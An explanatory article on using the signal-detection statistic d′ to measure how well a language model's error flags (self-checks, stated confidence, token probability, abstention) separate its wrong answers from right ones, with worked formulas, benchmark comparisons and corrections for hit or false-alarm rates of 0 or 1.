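# Using d′ to measure whether a model's error flags separate wrong answers from right ones

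## What does it mean for a model to flag its own errors, and how can the flags be scored?

Some of a large language model's answers will be wrong, but there is usually some sign of how far to trust each one. The model may output "no" when someone asks whether the answer is correct, give a low confidence, or have assigned the words of the answer a low probability. An *error flag* is any yes/no signal of this kind that marks an answer as possibly wrong. People use these flags to decide which answers to check.

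Good flags mark the wrong answers and not the right ones. The statistic d′ ("dee-prime") measures how well the flags distinguish the two, separately from how readily the model flags answers. It comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for yes/no decisions based on noisy evidence. Researchers have recently applied it to language models.

### Forms a flag can take

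The most direct way to get an error flag is to ask the model whether its answer is correct. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions. They then showed the model each of its answers and asked it to reply Y if the answer was correct or N if it was not, so each N is an error flag.

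When a model states its confidence as a number, say from 0 to 100, the experimenter converts it into a flag by picking a threshold and flagging every answer below it. Models use such scales coarsely. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites a finding by Dai that more than 78% of responses on a 0–100 scale used one of three round numbers. There are therefore very few points on the scale where moving the threshold changes which answers are flagged.

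Token probability requires no extra question, because the model computes it while answering. Cacioli averages the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token of the answer:

(1/L) × Σ log p(tᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer and tᵢ is the i-th token. A low average suggests that the answer may be wrong. Cacioli warns that the average measures fluency and reflects the model's wording habits as well as the quality of the answer. A correct answer with unusual phrasing may therefore have a low average. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, also lists sampling, in which the model is asked the same question several times and disagreement among its answers is treated as a warning.

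A model can also decline to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a test with four answer options and a fifth for not answering. The paper estimates the chance of choosing the fifth from the model's confidence and the question's difficulty, which recovers the threshold implicit in the model's choices. A refusal leaves no answer to mark, so to find out whether it was warranted, the experimenter needs the answer the model gives when it is required to answer.

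Scoring also requires a rule for what counts as declining. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a comparison of open models, 12.7% of replies in one format declared an abstention in the first sentence, and another 7.7% abstained without declaring it there. Nearly all abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were undeclared, so a scorer who read only first sentences would find almost no flags from these models.

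The remaining form of flag comes from the model's *activations*, the numbers passing through the network's inner layers, rather than from its words or probabilities. A classifier uses the activations to predict whether the answer is wrong. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to the activations at the line break just after the answer. They trained it mainly to predict the model's own Y or N verdict. A classifier meant to flag errors would instead learn from answers already marked right or wrong.

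It may seem odd that a model can reject an answer it has just chosen. Kumaran and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so the process that generated the answer offers no rival that it prefers. They argue that a partly independent evaluation takes place once the answer is complete, much as a person can recognise that a name is wrong without being able to recall the right one. Part of their evidence concerns the wrong answers alone. Among these, token probability did not predict which ones the model would go on to reject, whereas stated confidence did. The AUROC was 0.48 for token probability and 0.74 for confidence. (AUROC is here the chance that a randomly chosen rejected answer looks more suspect than a randomly chosen accepted one, and 0.5 is a coin toss.)

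Token probability can still be a useful flag, because even a model's most probable answer can have a low probability. In the same data, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as stated confidence did (0.76 against 0.74).

### The four counts

For scoring, only two facts about each answer matter: whether it is wrong, and whether it carries a flag. Crossing them gives a 2 × 2 table, and every score discussed below comes from its four counts. Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5% of the trivia questions correctly. In the self-check it confirmed 98% of its right answers, but it also endorsed 68% of its wrong ones. Scaled to 1,000 answers, these rounded figures give:

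| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer wrong** | 78 (hits) | 167 (misses) | 245 |
| **Answer right** | 15 (false alarms) | 740 (correct rejections) | 755 |
| **Total** | 93 | 907 | 1,000 |

Four proportions follow:

- The *hit rate* H is the share of wrong answers that carry a flag: 78/245, or 32%.
- The *false-alarm rate* F is the share of right answers that carry a flag: 15/755, or 2%.
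- The *error rate*, or base rate, is the share of all answers that are wrong: 245/1,000, or 24.5%.
- The *precision among flagged answers* is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong: 78/93, or 84%.

H and F each use a single row of the table. Precision uses a column, which mixes the rows, so it changes with the error rate even when H and F stay the same. In this example, a flag is good evidence of an error, but flags are rare and miss two thirds of the errors. Among the unflagged answers, 18% are wrong, which is not much better than the 24.5% error rate across all answers.

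When the goal is to detect errors, a hit is a flagged wrong answer. Many papers use the opposite labelling. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) defines a hit as high confidence in a correct answer, and both Kumaran and colleagues and Cacioli follow that convention. Both labellings give the same d′, but the usual measure of the threshold changes sign, so anyone comparing thresholds across papers has to check which labelling each one uses.

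### Answering, and judging the answer

A model that flags its own errors answers a question, which is the *type 1* task, and judges whether its answer is right, which is the *type 2* task. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a study of stated-confidence scales, makes the same distinction for language models between accuracy on the task and the ability to monitor that accuracy.

A model that answers more questions correctly is not necessarily better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Cacioli tested four small open models on trivia questions. Gemma-2-9B answered the most correctly (62.7%), but its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones least well (AUROC 0.76). The base version of Llama-3-8B answered the fewest correctly (47.8%), but its probabilities separated them best (0.85). Four models are too few to establish a rule, and on a second set of questions Cacioli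 found no relation between accuracy and how informative the probabilities were.

The type 2 task also differs from checking answers in general. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B judge both its own answers and planted ones. Its d′, where higher means better separation, was 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 when the wrong answers were planted but plausible, and 5.08 when they were planted and unrelated to the question. A likely reason is that a model's own mistakes are the wrong answers it found convincing enough to give. A test built from planted errors will therefore tend to overestimate how well a model can catch its own.

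### Why simpler scores mislead

The obvious score for flags, how often they agree with the truth, can favor useless flagging over useful flagging when right answers are much more common than wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and flags nothing. If every unflagged answer is treated as right, agreement is 90%, but the user has learned nothing about which ten answers are wrong. If the model instead flags six of its ten wrong answers and nine of its 90 right ones, agreement drops to 87%, but a user who checks only the 15 flagged answers will find six of the ten errors.

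*GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models that read images accept false claims about a location, rejects raw accuracy on similar grounds. A model that answers "no" to everything gets every false claim right while showing no spatial discrimination. Raw accuracy also depends on the mix of true and false claims, which is chosen by the experimenters and is not a property of the model.

The hit rate is also inadequate on its own, because a model can reach 100% by flagging every answer, which makes its false-alarm rate 100% too. A model that never flags has a false-alarm rate of 0% but catches none of its errors. Judging the flags therefore requires both rates.

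*Balanced accuracy* averages the hit rate with the share of right answers left unflagged, which corrects for unequal numbers of right and wrong answers. But it can hide whether a model flags too few answers or too many. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a similar problem, deciding whether to call an external tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The models were about equally good at distinguishing cases that needed the tool from cases that didn't, but they needed opposite corrections.

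Correlating flags with errors has the same problem. Fleming and Lau point out that the ordinary correlation between accuracy and confidence changes with a person's general tendency to report high confidence, even if their ability to tell right from wrong answers stays the same.

Signal detection theory replaces H and F with two numbers that measure discriminability and the flagging threshold separately. *Discriminability* is how well the underlying signal separates wrong answers from right ones, regardless of the threshold. d′ estimates it by converting both rates to standard-deviation units and subtracting the converted F from the converted H. The *flagging threshold*, or criterion, is how strong the signal of an error must be before the model flags an answer.

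### Discriminability and calibration

Most evaluations of language models' confidence measure *calibration*, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual share of right answers. Cacioli uses two imaginary models to show how this differs from separating wrong answers from right ones. Model A states 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors because it is the same for every answer. Model B states 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and it is right 80% of the time. It is poorly calibrated, but flagging answers below any threshold between 60% and 95% catches every error and no right answers.

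The standard calibration score, *expected calibration error*, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. Model A scores 0, which is ideal, and Model B scores 0.16. This score therefore favors Model A, even though Model A's confidence carries no information about its errors.

The *Brier score* is less easily fooled. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Fleming and Lau give its standard decomposition:

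Brier score = outcome variance + miscalibration − resolution

Outcome variance is the error rate times the share of right answers. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual share right. Resolution is the variance in the share right across confidence levels, so it is the part that measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Model A's Brier score is 0.09 + 0 − 0 = 0.09. Model B's is 0.16 + 0.074 − 0.16 = 0.074, with resolution as high as its error rate allows. Model B's score is better, but only slightly, because the Brier score combines calibration, resolution and accuracy in one figure.

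Calibration is still useful to anyone who needs a probability, for instance to weigh the harm of acting on a wrong answer. It is also much easier to fix than a failure to separate wrong answers from right ones. Relabelling Model B's "95" as 100 and its "60" as 0 would calibrate it perfectly. Model A gives every answer the same value, so relabelling that value can't help it pick out an error.

### Where the method comes from

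Much of the early work on detection dealt with radar, where an operator has to decide whether a blip is an aircraft or noise. By 1954, researchers had worked out the mathematical theory and psychologists had begun to apply it to human observers. The standard account is Green and Swets's 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes a simple model in which the observer's evidence on each occasion is a single number. The number varies but tends to be larger when a signal is present, and the observer says "yes" whenever it exceeds a criterion. The best criterion depends on how common signals are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Landy's example is an airport baggage screener. Bombs are extremely rare, which is a reason to demand strong evidence before opening a suitcase, but missing one would be a disaster, which is a reason to act on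 weak evidence. Both considerations affect where the screener should set the criterion, but neither changes how easy a bomb is to see on the screen.

In 1959, Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner applied the method to people's judgments of their own responses, and the name "type 2" comes from them. In their version, observers judge whether their own response was correct, rather than whether a tone sounded or a light flashed. For error flags, we treat wrong answers as the signal and right answers as the noise. The calculation is the same, but it assumes that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal spread. That assumption is much less secure for judgments of one's own answers, where Fleming and Lau call it "highly problematic".

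## How is d′ calculated, and what does a value mean?

An evaluator needs only the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F to calculate d′. The formula and the meaning of its result both follow from a simple model of how flags arise.

### Two curves and a threshold

When Landy's model of detection is applied to error flags, its single number is an answer's level of suspicion, which tends to be higher when the answer is wrong. The evaluator can sometimes see this number, for instance when it is 100 minus the model's stated confidence. When the model replies only Y or N, the number is hidden and the evaluator has to work backwards from the flags. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example of each case from psychology. A clinician who diagnoses an attention disorder whenever a child scores 10 or more on a checklist is using a visible number,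 while a listener who reports a faint tone is using a perceived loudness that nobody else can observe.

Both right and wrong answers vary in how suspect they look. To calculate d′, we assume that suspicion is normally distributed in each group, with the same standard deviation but a higher mean for wrong answers. The units of suspicion are arbitrary, so we can set the mean for right answers to 0 and both standard deviations to 1. The mean for wrong answers is then d′, the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The model flags every answer whose suspicion exceeds a threshold t.

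Two functions connect this picture to the observed rates. Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard normal curve that lies to the left of x. The function z is its inverse, so z(p) is the point with a share p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The false-alarm rate is the share of the right-answer curve above t, and the hit rate is the share of the wrong-answer curve above t:

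F = Φ(−t), so t = −z(F)

H = Φ(d′ − t), so d′ = z(H) + t

Substituting the first result into the second gives the formula:

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

The usual measure of the flagging threshold, c, is the distance from t to the point where the two curves cross. Because the curves have the same shape, they cross halfway between their means, at d′/2:

**c = t − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)]**

A positive c means that the model flags an answer only when the evidence of an error is stronger than at the halfway point, and a negative c means that weaker evidence is enough. At c = 0, the share of wrong answers it fails to flag equals the share of right answers it flags.

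The zero point of c depends on where the two curves lie, which depends on the questions. So Dong and colleagues warn that values of c from different benchmarks have no common zero. A model with c = 0.5 on trivia and c = 0.2 on law questions doesn't necessarily have a lower threshold for flagging answers to the law questions.

The calculation converts two numbers, H and F, into two others, d′ and c. A pair of normal curves with equal spread can be found to fit any H and F strictly between 0 and 1, so a single pair of rates isn't enough to test whether the curves are actually normal or equally spread.

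### A worked example

A model answers 60 questions and gets 15 wrong. It flags 9 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer wrong** | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| **Answer right** | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| **Total** | 14 | 46 | 60 |

H is 9/15 = 0.60 and F is 5/45 = 0.11. In a spreadsheet, the function NORM.S.INV gives z(0.60) = 0.25 and z(5/45) = −1.22. Therefore:

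d′ = 0.25 − (−1.22) = 1.47

c = −½(0.25 − 1.22) = 0.48

The average wrong answer is thus 1.47 standard deviations more suspect than the average right one. Since Φ(1.47) is 0.93, it looks more suspect than 93% of the right answers. The positive c means that the model's threshold for flagging is somewhat high. If the threshold were halfway between the two averages and d′ stayed the same, H would rise to 0.77 and F to 0.23. The model would then flag about 12 of the 15 errors instead of 9, but also about 10 right answers instead of 5.

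d′ converts H and F to standard deviations before subtracting because a given difference in percentage points represents a larger shift in the threshold near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 55% takes a shift of 0.13 standard deviations, while going from 1% to 6% takes 0.77. OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of two people in a memory test. One has H = 0.84 and F = 0.16, and the other has H = 0.98 and F = 0.50. H − F is 0.68 for the first person and 0.48 for the second, but d′ is about 2.0 for both, because the second person just says "yes" more readily.

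Rounding the rates is also risky because z is steep near 0 and 1. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that changing the fourth significant digit of a rate can often change the second significant digit of d′. It is therefore best to calculate d′ from the counts rather than from rounded percentages.

### Flagging wrong answers or trusting right ones

The 60-answer example shows why the opposite labelling, in which trust in a right answer counts as a hit, leaves d′ alone but reverses the sign of c. The model trusts 40 of its 45 right answers, so the hit rate is now 0.89. It also trusts 6 of its 15 wrong answers, which makes the false-alarm rate 0.40. The results are:

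d′ = z(0.89) − z(0.40) = 1.22 − (−0.25) = 1.47

c = −½(1.22 − 0.25) = −0.48

If a hit is redefined as leaving a right answer unflagged, the new hit rate is 1 − F and the new false-alarm rate is 1 − H. Because the normal curve is symmetric, z(1 − p) = −z(p), so d′ stays the same and c changes sign. Both values of c describe the same behaviour, since a bias against flagging answers is a bias towards trusting them.

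Some authors also cause confusion by leaving the minus sign out of the formula for c. In one OECS article, the text gives c = −1 for a person who says "yes" too readily, but the formula for the table has no minus sign and would give +1. A reader comparing thresholds therefore has to check the formula as well as the labelling.

### From d′ to AUROC

AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, follows directly from d′ if the two curves are normal with equal spread. Take one wrong answer and one right answer at random and subtract the right one's suspicion from the wrong one's. The difference has a mean of d′. Its variance is 2, because the variances of the two answers add. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore:

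**AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)**

For the worked example, this gives Φ(1.04) = 0.85, so a randomly chosen wrong answer would have a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right answer 85% of the time.

The table below gives the AUROC for each d′, along with pairs of rates that a model could have at that value. The third and fourth columns hold F fixed, and the last column sets the threshold at the halfway point, where c = 0.

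| d′ | AUROC | H if F = 0.05 | H if F = 0.20 | H and F if c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.69 and 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.77 and 0.23 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.84 and 0.16 |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.89 and 0.11 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.93 and 0.07 |

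At d′ = 0, the model flags right and wrong answers equally often, so its flags carry no information. d′ has no upper limit. A negative value means the model flags right answers more often than wrong ones, which can happen by chance in a small sample or because someone has mixed up the labels.

The table also shows how much the threshold matters. A model with d′ = 1.0 that flags 5% of its right answers will catch about a quarter of its errors. To catch more than half of them at the same d′, it would have to flag 20% of its right answers.

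### Asking a model whether it knows the answer

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) calculated d′ for three commercial models and for smaller open models that they later trained. They used TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, such as "Which city does David Soul come from?"

The researchers gave the model each question twice, in separate contexts. The first time, they asked for an answer in keywords, which they marked as right or wrong. The second time, they asked "Do you know the answer to the following question?" and told the model to return "Yes" if it knew and was sure, and "No" otherwise. Here a "No" is the error flag. H is the share of "No" responses among the questions the model got wrong, and F is the share among those it got right.

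The model says Yes or No in a separate context, where it can't see its answer. Park and colleagues separated the contexts so that the model wouldn't confirm an answer merely because it had just produced it. But without the answer, the model can't notice that a name or date looks wrong. It can only judge whether it is likely to get the question right. Kumaran and colleagues measured a d′ of 1.67 when Gemma 3 27B judged its own answers. That value isn't directly comparable with the ones below, because both the task and the models differ.

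Park and colleagues also report *raw agreement*, the share of questions on which the Yes or No matched the marking. They don't print H and F for these models, but their published percentages are enough to rebuild both. GPT 5.2, for example, answered 85.24% of the questions correctly and said No to 7.41% of them. Of the questions to which it said No, it had answered 53.95% correctly in the other context. For every 1,000 questions, that means:

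- 147.6 wrong answers, of which 34.1 had a No, so H = 0.23
- 852.4 right answers, of which 40.0 had a No, so F = 0.05

With the unrounded rates, z(H) is −0.73 and z(F) is −1.68, which gives d′ = 0.94, the published value. The same steps reproduce the published d′ of the other two models:

| | Accuracy | Raw agreement | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.19% | 81.87% | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
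| GPT 5.2 | 85.24% | 84.66% | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.68% | 90.71% | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 1.54 |

(The values of c are calculated here from the rebuilt rates, with a No on a wrong answer as a hit. Park and colleagues count a Yes on a right answer as a hit, which would make each c negative.)

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest raw agreement but the lowest d′. It said Yes to 96% of the questions, and a model that rarely flags gets high agreement when most of its answers are right, as in the earlier example of a model that flags nothing. If Gemini had said Yes to every question, its raw agreement would have equaled its accuracy, 92.68%, instead of 90.71%. The other two models would also have had higher raw agreement if they had said Yes to everything. All three got so many questions right that they said No to more right answers than wrong ones, and each No to a right answer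 lowers raw agreement.

A similar reversal occurs in *GeoContext*, where ranking the models by accuracy gave the opposite order from ranking them by d′, because the models differed sharply in how readily they accepted a claim about a location.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.2 have nearly the same d′, but Claude flagged its answers much more often. It flagged almost half of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones, while GPT 5.2 flagged less than a quarter of its wrong answers and only 5% of its right ones. Under the two-curve model, almost all of this difference comes from the threshold. If GPT 5.2 had flagged often enough to match Claude's false-alarm rate, its predicted hit rate would be 0.47, close to Claude's 0.48. Whether Claude's threshold is better depends on how the harm of missing a wrong answer compares with the effort of checking a right one.

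### Checking d′ against a measured AUROC

For open models, Park and colleagues could also use the probabilities that each model gave to "Yes" and "No". They calculated the model's confidence on each question as P(Yes)/[P(Yes) + P(No)] and measured AUROC directly from these scores. If the two-curve model is right, this AUROC should be close to Φ(d′/√2).

The AUROC predicted from d′ is close to the measured one for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Before any extra training, its d′ was 0.64, which predicts an AUROC of 0.67, and the measured value was 0.68. The prediction is poor for the 1.5-billion version, whose d′ of 0.20 predicts an AUROC of 0.56, well below the measured 0.67. The 3-billion version had a higher d′ than the 1.5-billion version (0.29 against 0.20) but a lower measured AUROC (0.60 against 0.67).

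The discrepancy is possible because d′ here uses only the point at which the model switches from No to Yes, whereas AUROC uses every possible threshold. The conversion between them fails if the curves aren't normal or differ in spread. Park and colleagues add that small fluctuations near the switching point can change the recorded Yes or No, which would affect d′ more than AUROC. For the 1.5-billion model, the probabilities clearly contained more information about errors than the Yes and No replies did. An evaluator with only the replies would have underestimated how useful the model's underlying confidence could be.

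### Is a d′ of 1 good?

Park and colleagues describe a d′ around 0.5 as low, around 1.0 as moderate, and 2.5 or more as near-perfect and effectively the ceiling. By these labels, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have roughly moderate discriminability, and Gemini 3 Flash falls between low and moderate.

These bands are conventions, and other sources draw the lines elsewhere. MRC CBU's *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates*, an online lookup table, italicizes every d′ above 2 as atypical, a rule it credits to UCLA's statistics department. Values can also exceed 2.5. Gemma 3 27B reached 5.08 when Kumaran and colleagues asked it to reject planted answers unrelated to the question.

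The label "near-perfect" can also mislead someone who has to act on the flags. Suppose a model with d′ = 2.5 gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and its flagging threshold is halfway between the means of the two distributions. It will miss about 11 errors and flag about 95 right answers. That performance may be excellent for a trivia assistant but unacceptable for an assistant that checks drug doses.

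Stanislaw and Todorov acknowledge that values of d′ are often hard to interpret because the units are standard deviations. One remedy is to compare signals on the same questions. If a model's stated confidence gives a d′ of 1.0 and its token probability gives 1.5, token probability better separates its errors from its right answers. Another remedy is to convert d′ into rates. The table above shows that if a user accepts flags on 5% of right answers, a signal with a d′ of 1.0 catches 26% of errors and one with a d′ of 2.0 catches 64%, provided that the two-curve model holds.

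### Why one rate is not enough

Some published figures describe only one of the two rates, and no formula can recover d′ from them. One such figure is the "hallucination rate" published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. It comes from a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The rate is:

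hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The updated benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses the same definition. It is a reasonable way to measure how often a model that doesn't give the right answer gives a wrong one, instead of declining or giving a partially correct answer.

If we treat declining as a flag, one minus this rate looks like a hit rate. But d′ also requires the false-alarm rate, which is the share of questions the model could have answered correctly that it declined. We can't calculate that from the benchmark, because we don't know how the model would have answered the questions it declined. The apparent hit rate is also unreliable, because its denominator includes declined questions that the model might have got right.

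Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 45 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 15/55, or 27%. Now suppose someone requires it to answer the 40 it declined. Two possible outcomes are:

- It gets 36 of the 40 wrong. Then it had declined 36 of the 51 questions it would get wrong and 4 of the 49 it would get right, so H = 0.71, F = 0.08 and d′ = 1.94.
- It gets 10 of the 40 wrong. Then it had declined 10 of 25 and 30 of 75, so H and F are both 0.40 and d′ = 0.

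The published rate is 27% in both cases, but in the first the model declined mostly questions it didn't know, and in the second it did no better than declining at random.

This ambiguity affects comparisons between real models. In the 2025 results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high setting each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but the hallucination rate was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. These counts don't show whether Grok 4 was better at separating what it knew from what it didn't, or just declined more readily and passed over questions it would have got right.

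A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0%, the best possible. It would also score 0 on Jackson and colleagues' main measure, which subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones, and that would be enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. They say such behaviour is rare in practice, and the model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions. But a low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. In December 2026, the lowest rates listed by Artificial Analysis were 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, and then 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates that it has only 1.7 billion parameters.

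An evaluator can obtain the missing rate by re-asking the questions the model declined and requiring an answer, or by collecting an answer and a separate Yes or No for every question, as Park and colleagues did. Both methods give each question a graded answer and a flag, which are needed to calculate H and F.

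## What happens to d′ when every error is flagged, or no right answer is?

The formula d′ = z(H) − z(F) gives no usable number when either rate is exactly 0 or 1. Because the tails of a normal curve never end, z grows without limit as a rate approaches 1. For example, z(0.99) is 2.33, z(0.999) is 3.09, and z(0.9999) is 3.72. If a model flags every wrong answer, z(H) is infinite and so is d′, whether the model flags 1% of its right answers or 60%. d′ is also infinite if the model flags no right answers, because z(0) is minus infinity. If it flags every answer, the formula subtracts infinity from infinity, which has no value. Stanislaw and Todorov report that most researchers take d′ to be 0 in that case.

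An infinite d′ usually results from a small test, not perfect flags. Suppose a model flags 80% of its errors in the long run. If a test contains only five wrong answers, the chance that it flags all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With 15 wrong answers, the chance is 3.5%. The false-alarm rate can also be 0 by chance. A model that flags 5% of its right answers in the long run has a 10% chance of flagging none of 45. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in designing tests of how well people check an AI's work, where rates of 0 and 1 are common because each exercise contains only a few errors.

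### Ways to get a finite value

Suppose a model answers 50 questions, gets five wrong, and rates its suspicion of each answer as high, medium or low. The evaluator counts high and medium ratings as flags.

| | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer wrong** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| **Answer right** | 1 | 4 | 40 | 45 |

The model flagged all five wrong answers and five of the 45 right ones, so H = 1, F = 0.11 and d′ is infinite.

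The *1/(2N) rule* changes only extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of answers used to compute that rate. Here N is 5, so H becomes 0.90, as if the model had missed half an error. F stays at 0.11, and d′ = 1.28 + 1.22 = 2.50. Stanislaw and Todorov call this the most common remedy, and several computer programs have it built in.

The *log-linear correction* adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, which raises each row total by 1:

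H = (5 + 0.5)/(5 + 1) = 0.917

F = (5 + 0.5)/(45 + 1) = 0.120

d′ = 1.38 + 1.18 = 2.56

Advocates of the log-linear correction apply it to every table, even those with no extreme rate, so that all results are treated the same way. In the earlier 60-answer example, it lowers H from 9/15 = 0.60 to 9.5/16 = 0.594 and raises F from 5/45 = 0.111 to 5.5/46 = 0.120, so d′ falls from about 1.47 to 1.41. The 1/(2N) rule would leave d′ at 1.47.

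Both rules depend on the number 0.5, which is a convention. If we instead add 0.25 to each count of the 50-answer table, d′ is 2.89. If we treat the model as having missed only 0.0001 of an error, d′ is 5.33. We can't tell which of these values is closest to the true d′, because the counts are consistent with any sufficiently high hit rate.

An evaluator can avoid invented fractions by dropping the case, or by rerunning the test until neither rate is extreme, but this throws out the model's best results. With five wrong answers, the highest hit rate left is 4/5, which gives a d′ of only 2.06 at the same false-alarm rate.

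The evaluator can also use the ratings to avoid a rate of 0 or 1. If only high suspicion counts as a flag, then H = 3/5 = 0.60, F = 1/45 = 0.022 and d′ = 0.25 + 2.01 = 2.26, with no correction. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, recommends collecting graded ratings for this reason. A scale with several levels has several thresholds, and the evaluator can merge neighbouring levels until no rate is 0 or 1. The ratings also give an AUROC directly, which is 0.97 here, counting a tie between a wrong and a right answer as half.

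Ratings help only if the model spreads them over the scale. Hautus describes training human subjects to use all the categories, but Cacioli's paper noted that language models put most of their stated confidences on a few round numbers. Token probability is a finer scale. Neither ratings nor token probabilities make up for a shortage of errors, and the 2.26 above depends on the ratings of only five wrong answers.

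### How far the corrected values miss

Hautus tested how far a correction distorts d′ by simulating observers whose true d′ was fixed in advance. The evidence followed two normal curves with equal spread. Hautus varied true d′ from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5, used 20, 50, 100, 200 or 400 trials, and set the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 0.05, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 0.95. For each combination, Hautus ran 10,000 simulated experiments and applied both correction rules.

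In the conditions tested, the average log-linear estimate was below the true d′ and rose toward it as trials were added. The average estimate from the 1/(2N) rule was usually further from it and could be too high or too low. With a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of 3.12, compared with 2.98 for the log-linear rule.

The errors were worst when the threshold was extreme. In one case true d′ was 1, the false-alarm rate was 0.95 and there were 100 trials, half of them with a signal. The 1/(2N) rule gave an average d′ of 0.56. The true hit rate is 0.996, so an observer hits all 50 signals in about 82% of experiments. The rule then records a hit rate of 0.99, which has a z of 2.33 instead of the true 2.65. With 400 trials the average was still slightly low, at 0.95. The log-linear rule also underestimates d′ here, with an average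 of about 0.62 by exact calculation for the 100-trial case.

Few models flag 95% of their right answers, but many flag very few answers at all. The calculation is symmetrical, so d′ is underestimated at very low flag rates just as it is at very high ones. A model that flags 5% of its wrong answers and 0.4% of its right ones also has a true d′ of 1, and with 50 answers of each kind the 1/(2N) rule would again estimate it at 0.56 on average. When Hautus set the threshold halfway between the two curves, the log-linear estimate was nearly unbiased for more than 50 trials.

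These results favor the log-linear rule, but not decisively, because an estimate can be right on average and still vary widely from one test to the next. Hautus and Lee (2006), in *Estimating sensitivity and bias in a yes/no task*, compared broader families of corrections by mean square error, which reflects both bias and variability. A "1/N" rule and an adaptive version of the log-linear rule did best.

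### When right answers far outnumber wrong ones

A good model gives many more right answers than wrong ones, so H is calculated from far fewer answers than F. Adding 0.5 to a count matters more when the total is small, so the log-linear rule moves H towards 50% much more than it moves F. If H is low, this raises d′.

A model that flags nothing shows the effect most clearly. On the 50 questions above, its uncorrected H and F are both 0, so it doesn't separate wrong answers from right ones at all. The log-linear rule changes H to 0.5/6 = 0.083 and F to 0.5/46 = 0.011, which gives d′ = −1.38 + 2.29 = 0.91. The 1/(2N) rule gives 1.00. Under Park and colleagues' verbal labels, this model would have moderate discriminability. An evaluator should therefore set d′ to 0 by hand when both rates are 0 or both are 1, or report that the test can't measure it.

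Estimates of d′ can also be biased in less extreme cases. Suppose a model flags 10% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones in the long run, so its true d′ is 0.36. In tests with five wrong answers and 500 right ones, the average log-linear estimate would be about 0.59. So the finding that this rule underestimates d′ doesn't hold for tests in which errors are scarce and the model rarely flags them.

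### Exact averages, and why test size matters

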